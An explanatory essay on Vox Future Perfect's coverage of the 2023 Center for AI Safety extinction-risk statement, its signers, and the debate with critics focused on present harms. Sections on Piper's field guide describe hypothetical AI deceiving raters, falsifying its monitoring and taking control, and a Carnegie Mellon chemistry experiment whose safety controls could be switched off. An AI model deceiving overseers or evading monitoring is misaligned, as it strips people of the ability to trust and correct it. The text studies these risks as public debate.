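# Vox's Future Perfect on the Center for AI Safety's extinction-risk statement, May to June 2023

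## The one-sentence statement and the Vox section that covered it

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and engineers had signed it by the day of release. They included two of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

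Future Perfect, a section of the American news site Vox, was among the outlets that covered the warning. Its writers cover large problems that they think the rest of the press neglects. They were inspired by effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and effort do the most good. Effective altruists are also major funders of AI safety research. So the section's writers had been covering catastrophic AI risk for years before most newspapers did, and they were closer than most reporters to the people now issuing the warning.

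A few terms recur in the argument that followed. Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes disasters that some people survive but that permanently ruin humanity's future. Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, wrongful arrests, surveillance and disinformation.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe an "apparent conflict" between people who worry mainly about immediate harms and people who worry more about what powerful future systems might do. These groups are usually called the AI ethics camp and the AI safety camp. Their quarrel was several years old by 2023, and open letters and press attention made it more prominent. Much of it is about the distraction claim, that attention to extinction takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Within a day of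 the Statement, critics argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent.

### Why the Statement is 22 words long

The Center put a short preamble above the sentence. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the Statement itself. In it, the Center said that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were talking more about a broad range of urgent AI risks, but that people still found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The Center hoped the Statement would start that conversation and create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously.

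In game theory, something is "common knowledge" when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A worry that many people hold privately isn't common knowledge, because each of them can still think they are nearly alone. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, thought AI researchers were in roughly this position. He told the New York Times that there was a common misconception that only "a handful of doomers" had such fears, when many people would admit to them in private. He called the Statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

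Keeping the statement short served the same purpose. Hendrycks wanted signatures from experts who disagreed about which dangers were real and what anyone should do, and every added clause would have given some of them a reason to refuse. He told Roose that the Center had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would dilute the message. The Center first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. It then reached the big AI labs, where some employees signed too.

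Because the statement was drafted this way, a signature shows only that the signer thinks extinction from AI belongs on the short list of global priorities, not how likely they think it is, when it might come, or by what route. Someone who puts the odds at one in two and someone who puts them at one in a thousand could both sign, since even the lower figure is alarming when everyone could die. The word "alongside" also doesn't mean "equal to", though the Center's own publicists read it roughly that way. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim than the one people signed.

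Hendrycks presented the Statement as compatible with addressing present harms. In a Twitter thread that NPR (2023) quoted, he listed bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponization as urgent risks in the immediate future. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. None of this is in the 22-word Statement, which is what most people saw.

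### The pause letter

Two months earlier, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had organized a public warning with a specific demand. In this open letter, usually called the pause letter, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the day the Statement came out, treated the Statement as "yet another warning" of the same kind.

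The two documents drew different signatories, though. Elon Musk signed the pause letter, but Roose noted that not many people at the leading labs did, probably because an OpenAI engineer who signed would have been asking her own employer to stop work. The Statement included no such request, so Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could sign it and keep training models without contradicting its wording. Roose remarked on how odd it looked for executives to warn of grave risks from a technology that many of them were "furiously racing" to build.

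Some of those executives were promoting policies elsewhere. Altman had told a Senate subcommittee in May that the risks warranted government intervention, and he backed requiring makers of the largest models to get a government license. A week before the Statement, he and two OpenAI colleagues had proposed cooperation among the leading AI makers, more technical research, and an international safety body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. These were OpenAI's ideas, and neither Hinton nor any other signatory endorsed them by signing the Statement.

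### Who signed, and who did not

The Center checked each signature by email or through personal contact. Its website labels each signer as one of the "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Roose reports more than 350 signers on release day but doesn't break down the total. Among the first fifty names on the list as the Center later kept it, 29 are labeled as scientists and 21 as notable figures. Company heads appear in both groups, with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic listed as scientists and Altman as a notable figure.

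The scientists were the Center for AI Safety's most persuasive signatories, because it would be difficult to dismiss them as outsiders. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, according to the Center, the two most cited computer scientists ever, and both had recently become more worried about where the field was going. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, also signed. So did Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), and Ilya Sutskever, one of the scientists behind OpenAI's GPT models.

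Company leaders were the second group. Besides the three chief executives, the release-day signers included executives from Microsoft and Google. On the later list, twenty of the first fifty people held posts at firms that build AI models, including seven at Google or Google DeepMind and five at OpenAI. That share matters in weighing the Statement as evidence because these people had both inside knowledge of the technology and a commercial interest in how governments regulated it.

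Public figures and scholars from other fields also signed. On release day the Center named Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and mentioned professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu, the climate writer Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe all appear near the top of the later list. A week after the release, the Center wrote in a newsletter that the signers came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India and Brazil. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, did not sign, but he shared the Statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully".

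Meta was the most conspicuous absence, and the Center noted in its press release that none of the company's leaders had signed. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, did not sign, although the two scientists who shared the Turing Award with him for work on neural networks did. (The Center counted three Turing Award winners among the signers, but the third was Martin Hellman, a cryptographer.) The Statement was good evidence that fear of extinction had moved well inside the mainstream of the field, but it could not show what share of the field held that fear, because the Center collected signatures only from people who agreed.

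### Future Perfect

Vox launched Future Perfect on 15 October 2018 with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. Dylan Matthews and the editor Elbert Ventura were in charge. According to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), Matthews said that some topics that greatly affect people "didn't get as much coverage in traditional journalism", and that effective altruism offered a good way to approach them. The first stories covered extreme poverty and epidemics.

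Kelsey Piper, one of the section's first writers, traced the idea back further in *Future Perfect*, a talk she gave to effective altruists a year after the launch. Matthews and Ezra Klein, a founder of Vox, had once covered Senate procedure together at the Washington Post. Matthews would ask whether any of it was important, and Klein would reply that if they covered what was really important, they would never write about anything but malaria. Piper compared the section to sports journalism. Just as a sports reporter assumes that readers care about sports, Future Perfect's reporters would start by assuming that readers care about the most important questions in the world.

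Piper told the audience that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists, but that Future Perfect was "not an EA project". The founders had avoided putting the movement's name on the section, partly to protect their independence as journalists. If GiveWell, a charity evaluator that effective altruists admire, turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts, she said, Future Perfect would cover it in detail.

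Piper had also worried that popular articles about AI would teach millions of readers a simple story when they might need a more complicated one. In the simple story, technology companies are about to do something stupid and governments should regulate them first. In the complicated one, any developer, public or private, runs into very hard technical problems that may end badly even under rules that look strict. A reader could take either story from the Statement, because it left journalists to explain how the extinction would happen.

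Piper, Matthews and Sigal Samuel are the writers who matter most for the section's AI coverage in 2023. Piper had studied symbolic systems at Stanford, where she founded the student effective altruism group. In *Vox's Future Perfect is hiring* (2021), she said the stories she was proudest of included work on the case for catastrophic AI risk, so she held that view well before ChatGPT made it popular. Matthews had been the section's head writer from the start and was one of Vox's first three employees. Samuel was on the team by August 2022, when it had grown to nine people, according to the EA Forum's *Future Perfect*.

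### What the section published in those weeks

*AI is supposedly the new nuclear weapons* (Matthews, 2023), dated 29 June, a month after the Statement, addresses it directly. Matthews quotes the Statement in full in his second paragraph and tests the comparison in the rest of the article. He also cites Samuel's doubts about the supposed AI race between the United States and China. She suggests that Americans may overrate the value of being first and may wrongly assume that China will leave its AI companies unregulated. No Future Perfect article from May or June 2023 has been confirmed to be about the Statement alone. Piper also reported for Vox on work by Kevin Esvelt of MIT and his students, who found that language models could make it easier to create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. MIT News lists that article without a date, and its short summary does not mention the Statement.

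Matthews took the Statement to be "making the analogy explicitly" between AI and nuclear weapons, which reads a little too much into it. The signers compared the two risks as priorities without committing themselves to the view that the technologies are alike, and the same sentence also mentions pandemics. His reading fits the Center's press release better, since Hendrycks said in it that the world needed the conversations nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed.

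The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons was common that summer, and Matthews examined it carefully and found real similarities. Physicists went from discovering fission to building a working bomb in under seven years, and deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had advanced at a comparable pace since about 2009. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce in secret, and AI developers need specialized chips from a handful of factories, so governments could in principle track the chips.

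The differences between AI and nuclear weapons weaken the comparison. Nuclear weapons have one use, while AI looks like a general-purpose technology on the order of electricity, so Matthews thought a ban on advanced AI "clearly not viable". AI is also far easier to copy. His example was Vicuna, a chatbot that its makers built on a leaked Meta model for about $300 and judged to rival ChatGPT. North Korea, by contrast, spent an estimated $589 million on its nuclear program in 2022 alone. He concluded that glibly equating AI with nuclear weapons was probably a waste, that narrower comparisons, such as of arms races, might be worth making, and that broad international cooperation was the best way to handle a dangerous new technology.

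He was more guarded about extinction than the people he was quoting. He wrote that AI could do harm on the scale of nuclear war only in scenarios where AI systems take over, and that those are "necessarily much more speculative" because they require systems far more powerful than any that existed in 2023. He thought biased algorithms and AI-assisted bioweapons were more immediate and concrete dangers, and large enough to demand a lot of attention even without a takeover.

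## Future Perfect's case for taking the warning seriously

Kelsey Piper had been making the case at Vox for more than four years when the Statement came out. Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018) covered nine questions about advanced AI, including the idea that AI systems might one day design better AI systems. The headline of a later article, Piper's *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating* (2022), suggests the argument that if the people who build a technology are afraid of it, everyone else should probably pay attention.

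Reconstructed in steps, the argument has three premises. First, the people who signed the Statement know the technology better than almost anyone. Second, they sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and some of them had good reasons not to want to believe it. Third, when people like that fear something this bad, outsiders should take the risk seriously even if they can't check the reasoning themselves. The argument works even if the experts are wrong, as long as they are credible enough that ignoring them would be reckless.

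### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best support for the claim that the signers were both expert and sincere. *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023) collected what both men had been telling reporters. Hinton had not expected the systems he helped invent to become more intelligent than people, or at least not soon. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views. He now thought the machines were very close to human intelligence and would be "much more intelligent than us in the future", and he asked how people would survive that.

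He also had a more immediate fear, that nobody could keep bad actors from using AI for bad things. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." *ASI existential risk*, a later essay on superintelligent AI, quotes him as saying that for anyone who takes the existential risk seriously, "as I now do", it might be "quite sensible to ..."

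Bengio sounded more shaken. He had begun to question his life's work as AI came to look like a threat, and he told the BBC, "You could say I feel lost." He had advised Microsoft and collaborated with IBM. In March he was listed first on the pause letter. By the end of May he wanted governments to register and audit the companies behind tools like ChatGPT, as they do with makers of aircraft and medicines, and he wanted the people closest to these systems to have ethical training and some form of certification. *ASI existential risk* quotes his rough estimate of about a 20 percent chance that "it turns out catastrophic".

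Hinton changed his mind because of how capable the machines had become, and Bengio said that nobody knew how much time was left before AI got really dangerous. Neither man cited a particular experiment in these remarks. Their change of mind is still better evidence than a lifelong worry would be. Someone who has feared AI since college may have entered the field because of that fear, so it is weak evidence of what they learned there. Hinton and Bengio had spent decades building neural networks and had strong reasons to keep thinking well of them.

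Their views aren't quite independent, though, because the two have reportedly been friends for more than thirty years. Yann LeCun, who belongs to the same circle, did not change his mind.

Dylan Matthews and Piper say surprisingly little about all this in the long pieces they published that June. Matthews only names Hinton and Bengio among the signers, and Piper quotes one sentence from Bengio. No Future Perfect report on how the two men came to change their minds has turned up.

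Sincerity is harder to establish for the signers who run AI companies, because warning that their product is dangerous also makes it sound impressive. McCarty Carino (2023), in *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI*, raised this with Matthews in a radio interview that July. He answered that people like Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had taken up the work partly because they were worried, and had been writing about uncontrollable AI for years. If the warnings were a sales pitch, they would have had to start the con as undergraduates, which he called "a little far-fetched". He found it much easier to believe that they were mistaken, and said that on very advanced AI "we mostly have theory without a lot of evidence".

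### The experts who were not afraid

An outsider who defers to experts has to decide which ones, and LeCun is as much an expert as Hinton. Pringle quotes an article LeCun co-wrote four years earlier, which said that people "dramatically overestimate the threat of an accidental A.I. takeover." LeCun argued that we confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution as primates. He saw intelligence as a useful adaptation, like horns, with no more reason than horns to produce a wish to rule. In 2023 he was happy for governments to regulate AI products but saw no point in regulating research.

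This objection is right that Hinton's reasoning, at least as he gave it to reporters, has a gap. He had changed his mind about how intelligent the machines would become, but concluding that they would try to take control requires a further argument.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, was more puzzled than dismissive. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), published a week after the Statement, he wrote that he could see risks of bias, inaccuracy, lost jobs and concentrated power, but not how AI could lead to extinction. He relayed Chris Manning's view that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community was busy building useful software and did not share the fear. He also saw some merit in comparing the fear to old moral panics, such as the fears that elevators caused brain fever and that cars would destroy the world.

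But Ng noticed that this time the fear had "buy-in from prominent scientists", and he respected some of them enough to feel an "ethical responsibility to keep an open mind". He planned to talk to people who might explain the danger to him. The argument from expert judgement got Ng to look into the matter, though he didn't agree, which is more or less how it ought to work on someone who can't see the danger for himself.

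### Piper's field guide

Piper covered these disagreements most fully in *A Field Guide to AI Safety* (2023), published in June in Asterisk rather than Vox. Asterisk is a quarterly magazine funded by a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. The funding is relevant because the guide also describes the views of Open Philanthropy's own staff, and treats them sympathetically.

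She begins by denying that the fear of extinction is a fringe concern or "a decoy to distract from current harms". Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965, his colleague I. J. Good described how machines could outstrip people. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

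Today's AI companies can't have invented the fear, since none of them existed when Turing and Good were writing. That history doesn't show that Turing and Good were right, or rule out that a company might now find the fear convenient. Piper's stronger point is that much of the pressure on the companies to work on safety came from researchers with no financial stake in AI, some of whom would rather the technology didn't exist.

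She then stresses how little the worried experts agree on. By her count, more than 100 but fewer than 1,000 people were working on alignment, the problem of making extremely powerful AI do what its creators want. Some thought they faced near-certain death, while colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at about 5 percent. In her view, people build something they think might kill them because they disagree about what the danger is, so each can believe that their own approach is the one that helps.

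The signers of the Statement were no more united. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had second thoughts within two days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) expected any new security risks to become apparent long before superintelligent machines arrived. He was worried that AI and robots act directly on the physical world and that a single flaw can break every system of the same kind. He added that he should learn "not to sign on to group statements." His signature and Hinton's should not be read as support for the same view.

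### How would it actually happen?

The Statement doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone. A professor of AI complained about this in an essay that Freethink republished, *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* (2023). He had met many of the signers and thought them solid scientists who meant well, but they had offered "no tangible scenario". The Center for AI Safety's website listed eight kinds of risk, and he could see how only one, weaponization, might lead to extinction. Even there the main worry seemed to be chemical weapons, which are already banned. He put the burden of proof on those making the claim, and pointed out that when senators twice asked Sam Altman for his worst case, Altman said only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

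This is a fair criticism of the Statement, because wording that so many people could sign left nobody able to evaluate the warning from its text. It is a weaker criticism of the whole case, since Piper's guide describes two mechanisms in some detail.

One argument, from Machine Intelligence Research Institute founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, builds on Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thinks that intelligence has a critical point, which humans passed and chimpanzees did not. An AI that passed it could rapidly improve itself, and any small error in its goals would grow along with its abilities. Its makers would get no second try, because they wouldn't notice the error until the system was too capable for them to correct. He puts the chance at 99 percent that superhuman AI built under anything like current conditions would kill everyone. Piper accepts a weak version of the self-improvement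 argument, since AI already helps programmers and so probably speeds up the development of better AI. She finds the strong version "much more uncertain".

The other mechanism, which she associates with Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, needs no sudden leap. During training, companies had people rate the answers of chatbots like ChatGPT, and the models learned to give the kind of answer that people rate highly. This teaches a model to tell raters what they want to hear, even when it isn't true. Cotra's example is an AI that the Catholic Church trains in about 1500, which gets a worse rating for correctly reporting that the Earth goes around the Sun than for lying. A more capable model has more ways to exploit the same flaw, including falsifying whatever its makers use to monitor it.

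Such a model could still be very useful, so companies would sell it, and businesses would hand it more and more of their work. Eventually, billions of AI systems might do most of what people do, in an economy that people no longer understand or control. Vox's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, which was out by March 2023, had already argued that the AI of the time was fairly harmless because it understood the world poorly and had no access to the levers of power, and that developers were working hard to remove both limits.

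This largely answers LeCun, because a system doesn't need to want power to deceive people if its training rewarded deception. Piper also disputes LeCun's claim on Twitter that his own proposal would guarantee that AI systems would be "steerable and aligned". She calls the claim of a guarantee "false and, frankly, unserious", and quotes Bengio to the effect that no strong guarantees exist without a breakthrough. Her objection rebuts the guarantee, but not the milder view that alignment will turn out to be fairly easy. She says that a decent share of researchers at the leading labs hold that view, and that it's far too soon to rule it out.

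The step from losing control to extinction is the least supported part of the case, and the professor of AI could fairly remain dissatisfied. For this last stage, Piper lists several possibilities without committing to any: AI systems might win a war with weapons or plagues they invented, side with one country against the others, buy up nearly all the land and capital, or manipulate people. Most of these are ways of losing control, and people could still exist in a world where machines own the land.

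### Lessons from the bomb

Matthews's comparison with nuclear weapons includes a more concrete, though smaller, danger. He describes a Carnegie Mellon experiment in which researchers linked several language models into one system and told it to make chlorine gas. The system worked out the right compound and could instruct a "cloud laboratory", where customers run real chemistry remotely, to produce it. It also seemed able to make the nerve agents VX and sarin, and was stopped only by safety controls that a developer could easily switch off.

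Chemical weapons are already banned, but much of the information needed to make them is public, and people have been protected partly because only specialists can use it. Matthews compares losing that protection to the difference between Britain, where semiautomatic guns are hard to get, and the United States, where they aren't. A lone killer with a bioweapon might kill thousands or even millions of people, which would be horrifying but, as Matthews recognizes, still well short of extinction.

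The nuclear comparison also gave Matthews a precedent for experts who warn about their own work. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb project, because if Stalin learned of it from spies, the distrust could lead to an arms race. Churchill thought this absurd, but the arms race went much as Bohr had predicted. Matthews told McCarty Carino that governments should learn from this to be open about who is buying AI chips and who is training which models, so that countries can check on one another. He did not mean that anyone should publish everything, just as Bohr never proposed publishing instructions for building a bomb.

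Kim and Lesher objected to the comparison in *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project*, arguing that the nuclear scientists were driven by duty, while AI is driven by greed. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, criticized attempts to equate AI with a nuclear attack as resting on "a misleadingly simple analogy". Matthews had partly anticipated such criticism, admitting that the analogy tempts writers in part because they know a lot about the history of the bomb and very little about the future of AI.

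### How well do experts forecast?

Bohr is an imperfect example for this argument, because in 1939 he thought a nuclear weapon was wholly impractical. AI researchers' forecasts are also open to doubt. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, in the same issue of Asterisk as Piper's guide, looked at two surveys in which Katja Grace asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. The 352 experts who answered in 2016 seemed to do very well. Of the milestones Alexander could check, they had placed six too early and six too late, and only one fell outside their confidence interval.

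Nine milestones in the 2022 survey arrived earlier than the experts expected, and none arrived on time or late. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five of them, which the experts had placed between four and ten years away. They also predicted that AI would play poker at championship level in 2027, though a program had already done so in 2019. Even the 2016 answers look unreliable. The experts said machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2061, but gave 2138 when asked the same thing about every occupation. Alexander suspects that many respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot.

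These results should lower confidence in any expert's date or percentage, including Bengio's 20 percent. They are not very reassuring, however, because the errors in 2022 were all cases of researchers expecting AI to arrive more slowly than it did. The Statement also gives no date that could turn out wrong.

Piper's guide ends with a version of the argument that holds even if the forecasting is bad, because it starts from the experts' disagreement. If experts disagreed this much about whether a plane would land safely, she writes, nobody would let it take off, even though it would carry 200 people rather than 8 billion. On this view, LeCun and Ng's dissent weakens the case only if they persuade the worried experts or show that those experts aren't worth listening to.

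The plane analogy has problems too. Grounding a plane delays its passengers by a day, while Ng would say that holding back AI would prevent better medicine and safer cars from saving lives. Engineers also know from long experience what a safe plane looks like, and nobody has that experience with superhuman AI. But Piper asks for less than her analogy suggests. She concludes that high-stakes decisions under this much uncertainty "shouldn't be made unilaterally by whoever gets there first", and a person could accept that while thinking extinction very unlikely.

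## The case that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Kelsey Piper wrote about the quarrel between the "two factions" in Vox in August 2022, nine months before the Statement. She described AI ethics teams that worked mostly on privacy and on bias, such as software that gives a woman a lower credit limit than a man with identical qualifications. Alignment teams, which were rarer, worried that people's methods of oversight would become less and less meaningful as AI systems grew more powerful. Piper thought the two groups were often working on similar problems, since people were handing decisions to systems they didn't fully understand and couldn't always audit. She wrote that making those systems ever smarter "sets us up for disaster."

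A case from American health care supports her. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, describe an algorithm that was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them, though nobody had designed it to. An ethicist would call this bias, and an alignment researcher would call it a badly specified goal. The problem has the same structure as Ajeya Cotra's worry about chatbots that learn to please their raters.

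Much of the AI ethics camp was furious about the Statement, which is odd if the problems are so similar. Part of the explanation is that bias was only one of their concerns. They made three independent arguments, often together: that talk of extinction draws limited attention away from harms that already exist; that AI companies gain from warnings that make their products look powerful and let them shape regulation; and that people misusing AI are a more likely and more urgent danger than AI acting on its own.

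### The harms the critics had in mind

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI group until late 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, though Google maintains that she resigned. She and her colleagues had warned that models pick up the prejudices in the text they learn from, as Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) recounts. When researchers in California prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with "the white man worked as", it continued with a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor and the president, while for "the Black man" it produced "a pimp for 15 years."

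Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had also studied software that classifies faces and found error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent for white men. Police departments use facial recognition too, and by August 2023 Detroit faced three lawsuits over wrongful arrests. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours on robbery and carjacking charges after a false match. Gebru was also concerned about the low-paid workers behind AI systems. Content moderators in Kenya, some earning as little as $1.32 an hour, reported severe trauma from viewing violent and abusive material to help train ChatGPT to recognize it.

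The two camps mostly agree on facts like these. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who helped draft the Statement and collect signatures for it, cite a worse case themselves. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud, and its repayment demands pushed them into poverty.

The camps disagree about how such harms rank. Geoffrey Hinton said on CNN in May that Gebru's concerns weren't as "existentially serious" as his own. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the messaging app Signal, called this stunning. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she said she heard it as "Those aren't existential to me." Olson (2023), a Bloomberg columnist, quoted a similar objection that people jailed because of facial recognition could reasonably be said to face existential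 risk already.

Calling present harms "existential" stretches the term. A wrongful arrest can ruin a life, but it doesn't threaten the future of humanity, which is what Hinton was talking about. Whittaker has a better version of the point, which Belshaw reproduces in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She objects that the existential arguments imply a risk isn't big enough to care about until the most privileged people are in danger. Hinton later told Rolling Stone that he stood by his ranking, but added that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently."

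### Is there only so much attention to go around?

In the spring, critics including Gebru and the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni had faulted the pause letter for dwelling on speculative risks and disregarding harms that the industry was already causing. The Statement drew the same complaint. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, said in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* that talk of hypothetical risks distracted the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today." *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (Heikkilä, 2023) described how abruptly the conversation had changed, going in six months from chatbots composing funny sea shanties to AI causing human extinction.

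Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues made this argument most fully in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Three of the four are professors at Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, so they were disagreeing with a close colleague. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, that academics can't study everything, and that people take cues from one another about what to worry about. Calling something a *global priority* ranks it above other things. They note that humanity knows an asteroid could wipe it out but spends little on preventing that, because the odds are low and other problems are more pressing.

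Dan Hendrycks's reply that societies can manage several risks at once answers the simple form of this argument. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, support him with an example from risk management. They imagine a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year and also faces a long-term threat to its way of doing business. If two executives raise these concerns at the same meeting, a competent board plans for both. It needn't spend equally on them, and it might acknowledge a risk but tolerate it for now.

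But Richards and colleagues anticipated Hendrycks's reply and give an example it doesn't cover. If a government restricts the open release of AI models so that no one can build something uncontrollable with them, it may also make the models harder for outsiders to inspect, and it may protect the largest companies from competition. Even a government with unlimited attention would then have to choose between reducing extinction risk and addressing present harms. The reply does hold for measures that serve both goals. Brauner and Chan want independent audits, public monitoring of who uses large amounts of computing power, and human oversight of critical decisions, and none of these seems to work against Gebru's concerns.

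The distraction claim also depends on how likely extinction is, more than either side tended to admit. If extinction is extremely unlikely, as Richards and colleagues believe, nearly any effort spent on it is wasted and "distraction" is a fair word. The word makes no sense to someone who shares Bengio's rough guess of 20 percent. The critics compare the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes even a tiny probability decisive. That is a good objection to anyone who relies on a tiny probability, but it doesn't apply to Bengio, whose estimate is much higher.

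They think the probability is so low because AI needs people. People mine the metals, make the chips and run the power plants, so a superintelligent system would presumably want to keep them around. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, and each major step toward such an economy would be a "checkpoint" where people could stop. The slower scenario in Piper's guide is a direct challenge to this argument, because in that scenario people pass the checkpoints without stopping.

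Some critics would refuse to have this discussion at all. Sætra and Danaher quote the linguist Emily Bender, who said that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms and called them latecomers who ignore years of earlier criticism. Gebru has gone further and linked the fixation on existential risk to an ideology with roots in eugenics. Critics who hold these views don't trust the people asking for attention to extinction risk, so they consider the question of how to divide attention secondary. Piper's point about similar problems was unlikely to persuade them.

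### What the companies gain

Whittaker mainly distrusts corporations. In 2017 she began organizing Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for American military drones. She left Google in 2019. She says the company pushed her out, while Google says she chose to go. She told Fast Company that Hinton had not supported her, Gebru or Margaret Mitchell when they were taking risks to raise concerns inside Google. She called his warnings an "autumn-years redemption tour". She thinks talk of superintelligence hides the fact that a handful of companies decide what AI gets built and whom it serves.

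She also argued that there is no evidence that large models have "the spark of consciousness" and that people can still unplug the servers. The remark about consciousness doesn't rebut the arguments for extinction risk, since neither Good's intelligence explosion nor Cotra's account of training requires a conscious machine. Her point about ownership doesn't depend on that remark.

Critics thought the companies stood to gain publicity from the Statement. Baker called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signers to people shouting "hold me back!" before a fight. The columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that apocalyptic warnings about AI's power were good marketing for someone in Sam Altman's position, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023).

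Some critics suspected that the campaign was also meant to influence the law. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that it might be connected to AI executives' calls for regulation, and complained that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque. Social media companies had asked for regulation in earlier years and then got a say when lawmakers wrote the rules. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics scholar, called the Statement "openly regulatory interference" and suspected that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the executives who signed were the people best placed to use AI to gather wealth and power, and that the rules they proposed would secure their position. They compared the executives to a Prometheus who wants to profit from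 selling fire and also be trusted as the firefighter.

Hendrycks's reply doesn't address this, because a society could manage present and future risks together and still let OpenAI write the rules for both. Brauner and Chan give a more relevant answer. They say that most of the signers, themselves included, were academics who didn't work for the industry. That is good evidence that the Statement wasn't an industry ploy, but it doesn't show that the industry won't benefit. Dylan Matthews defends the executives on the grounds that some of them had been worried for years before they had anything to sell, but an entirely sincere person can still propose a licensing system that happens to shut out his smaller competitors.

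The same suspicion can also apply to critics of extinction talk. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who helped write the essay against making extinction a priority, was a vice president at Google. A company that sells AI may profit from a public belief that AI is extremely powerful, but also from a belief that its worst dangers are remote. Looking at whom proposed rules would constrain is more useful than guessing at motives, but the Statement proposed no rules.

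### People with AI, before AI alone

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan made a different argument that holds even for someone who cares only about catastrophes. They wrote that a "rogue human" with AI's help will probably be able to do whatever a rogue AI might one day do, and much earlier. The first problem to solve is therefore people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. They worried that concentrating on an autonomous machine could make matters worse by giving more control to people who might abuse it. Gebru's institute had made much the same point in its response to the pause letter, saying that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems." It circulated that response again after the Statement.

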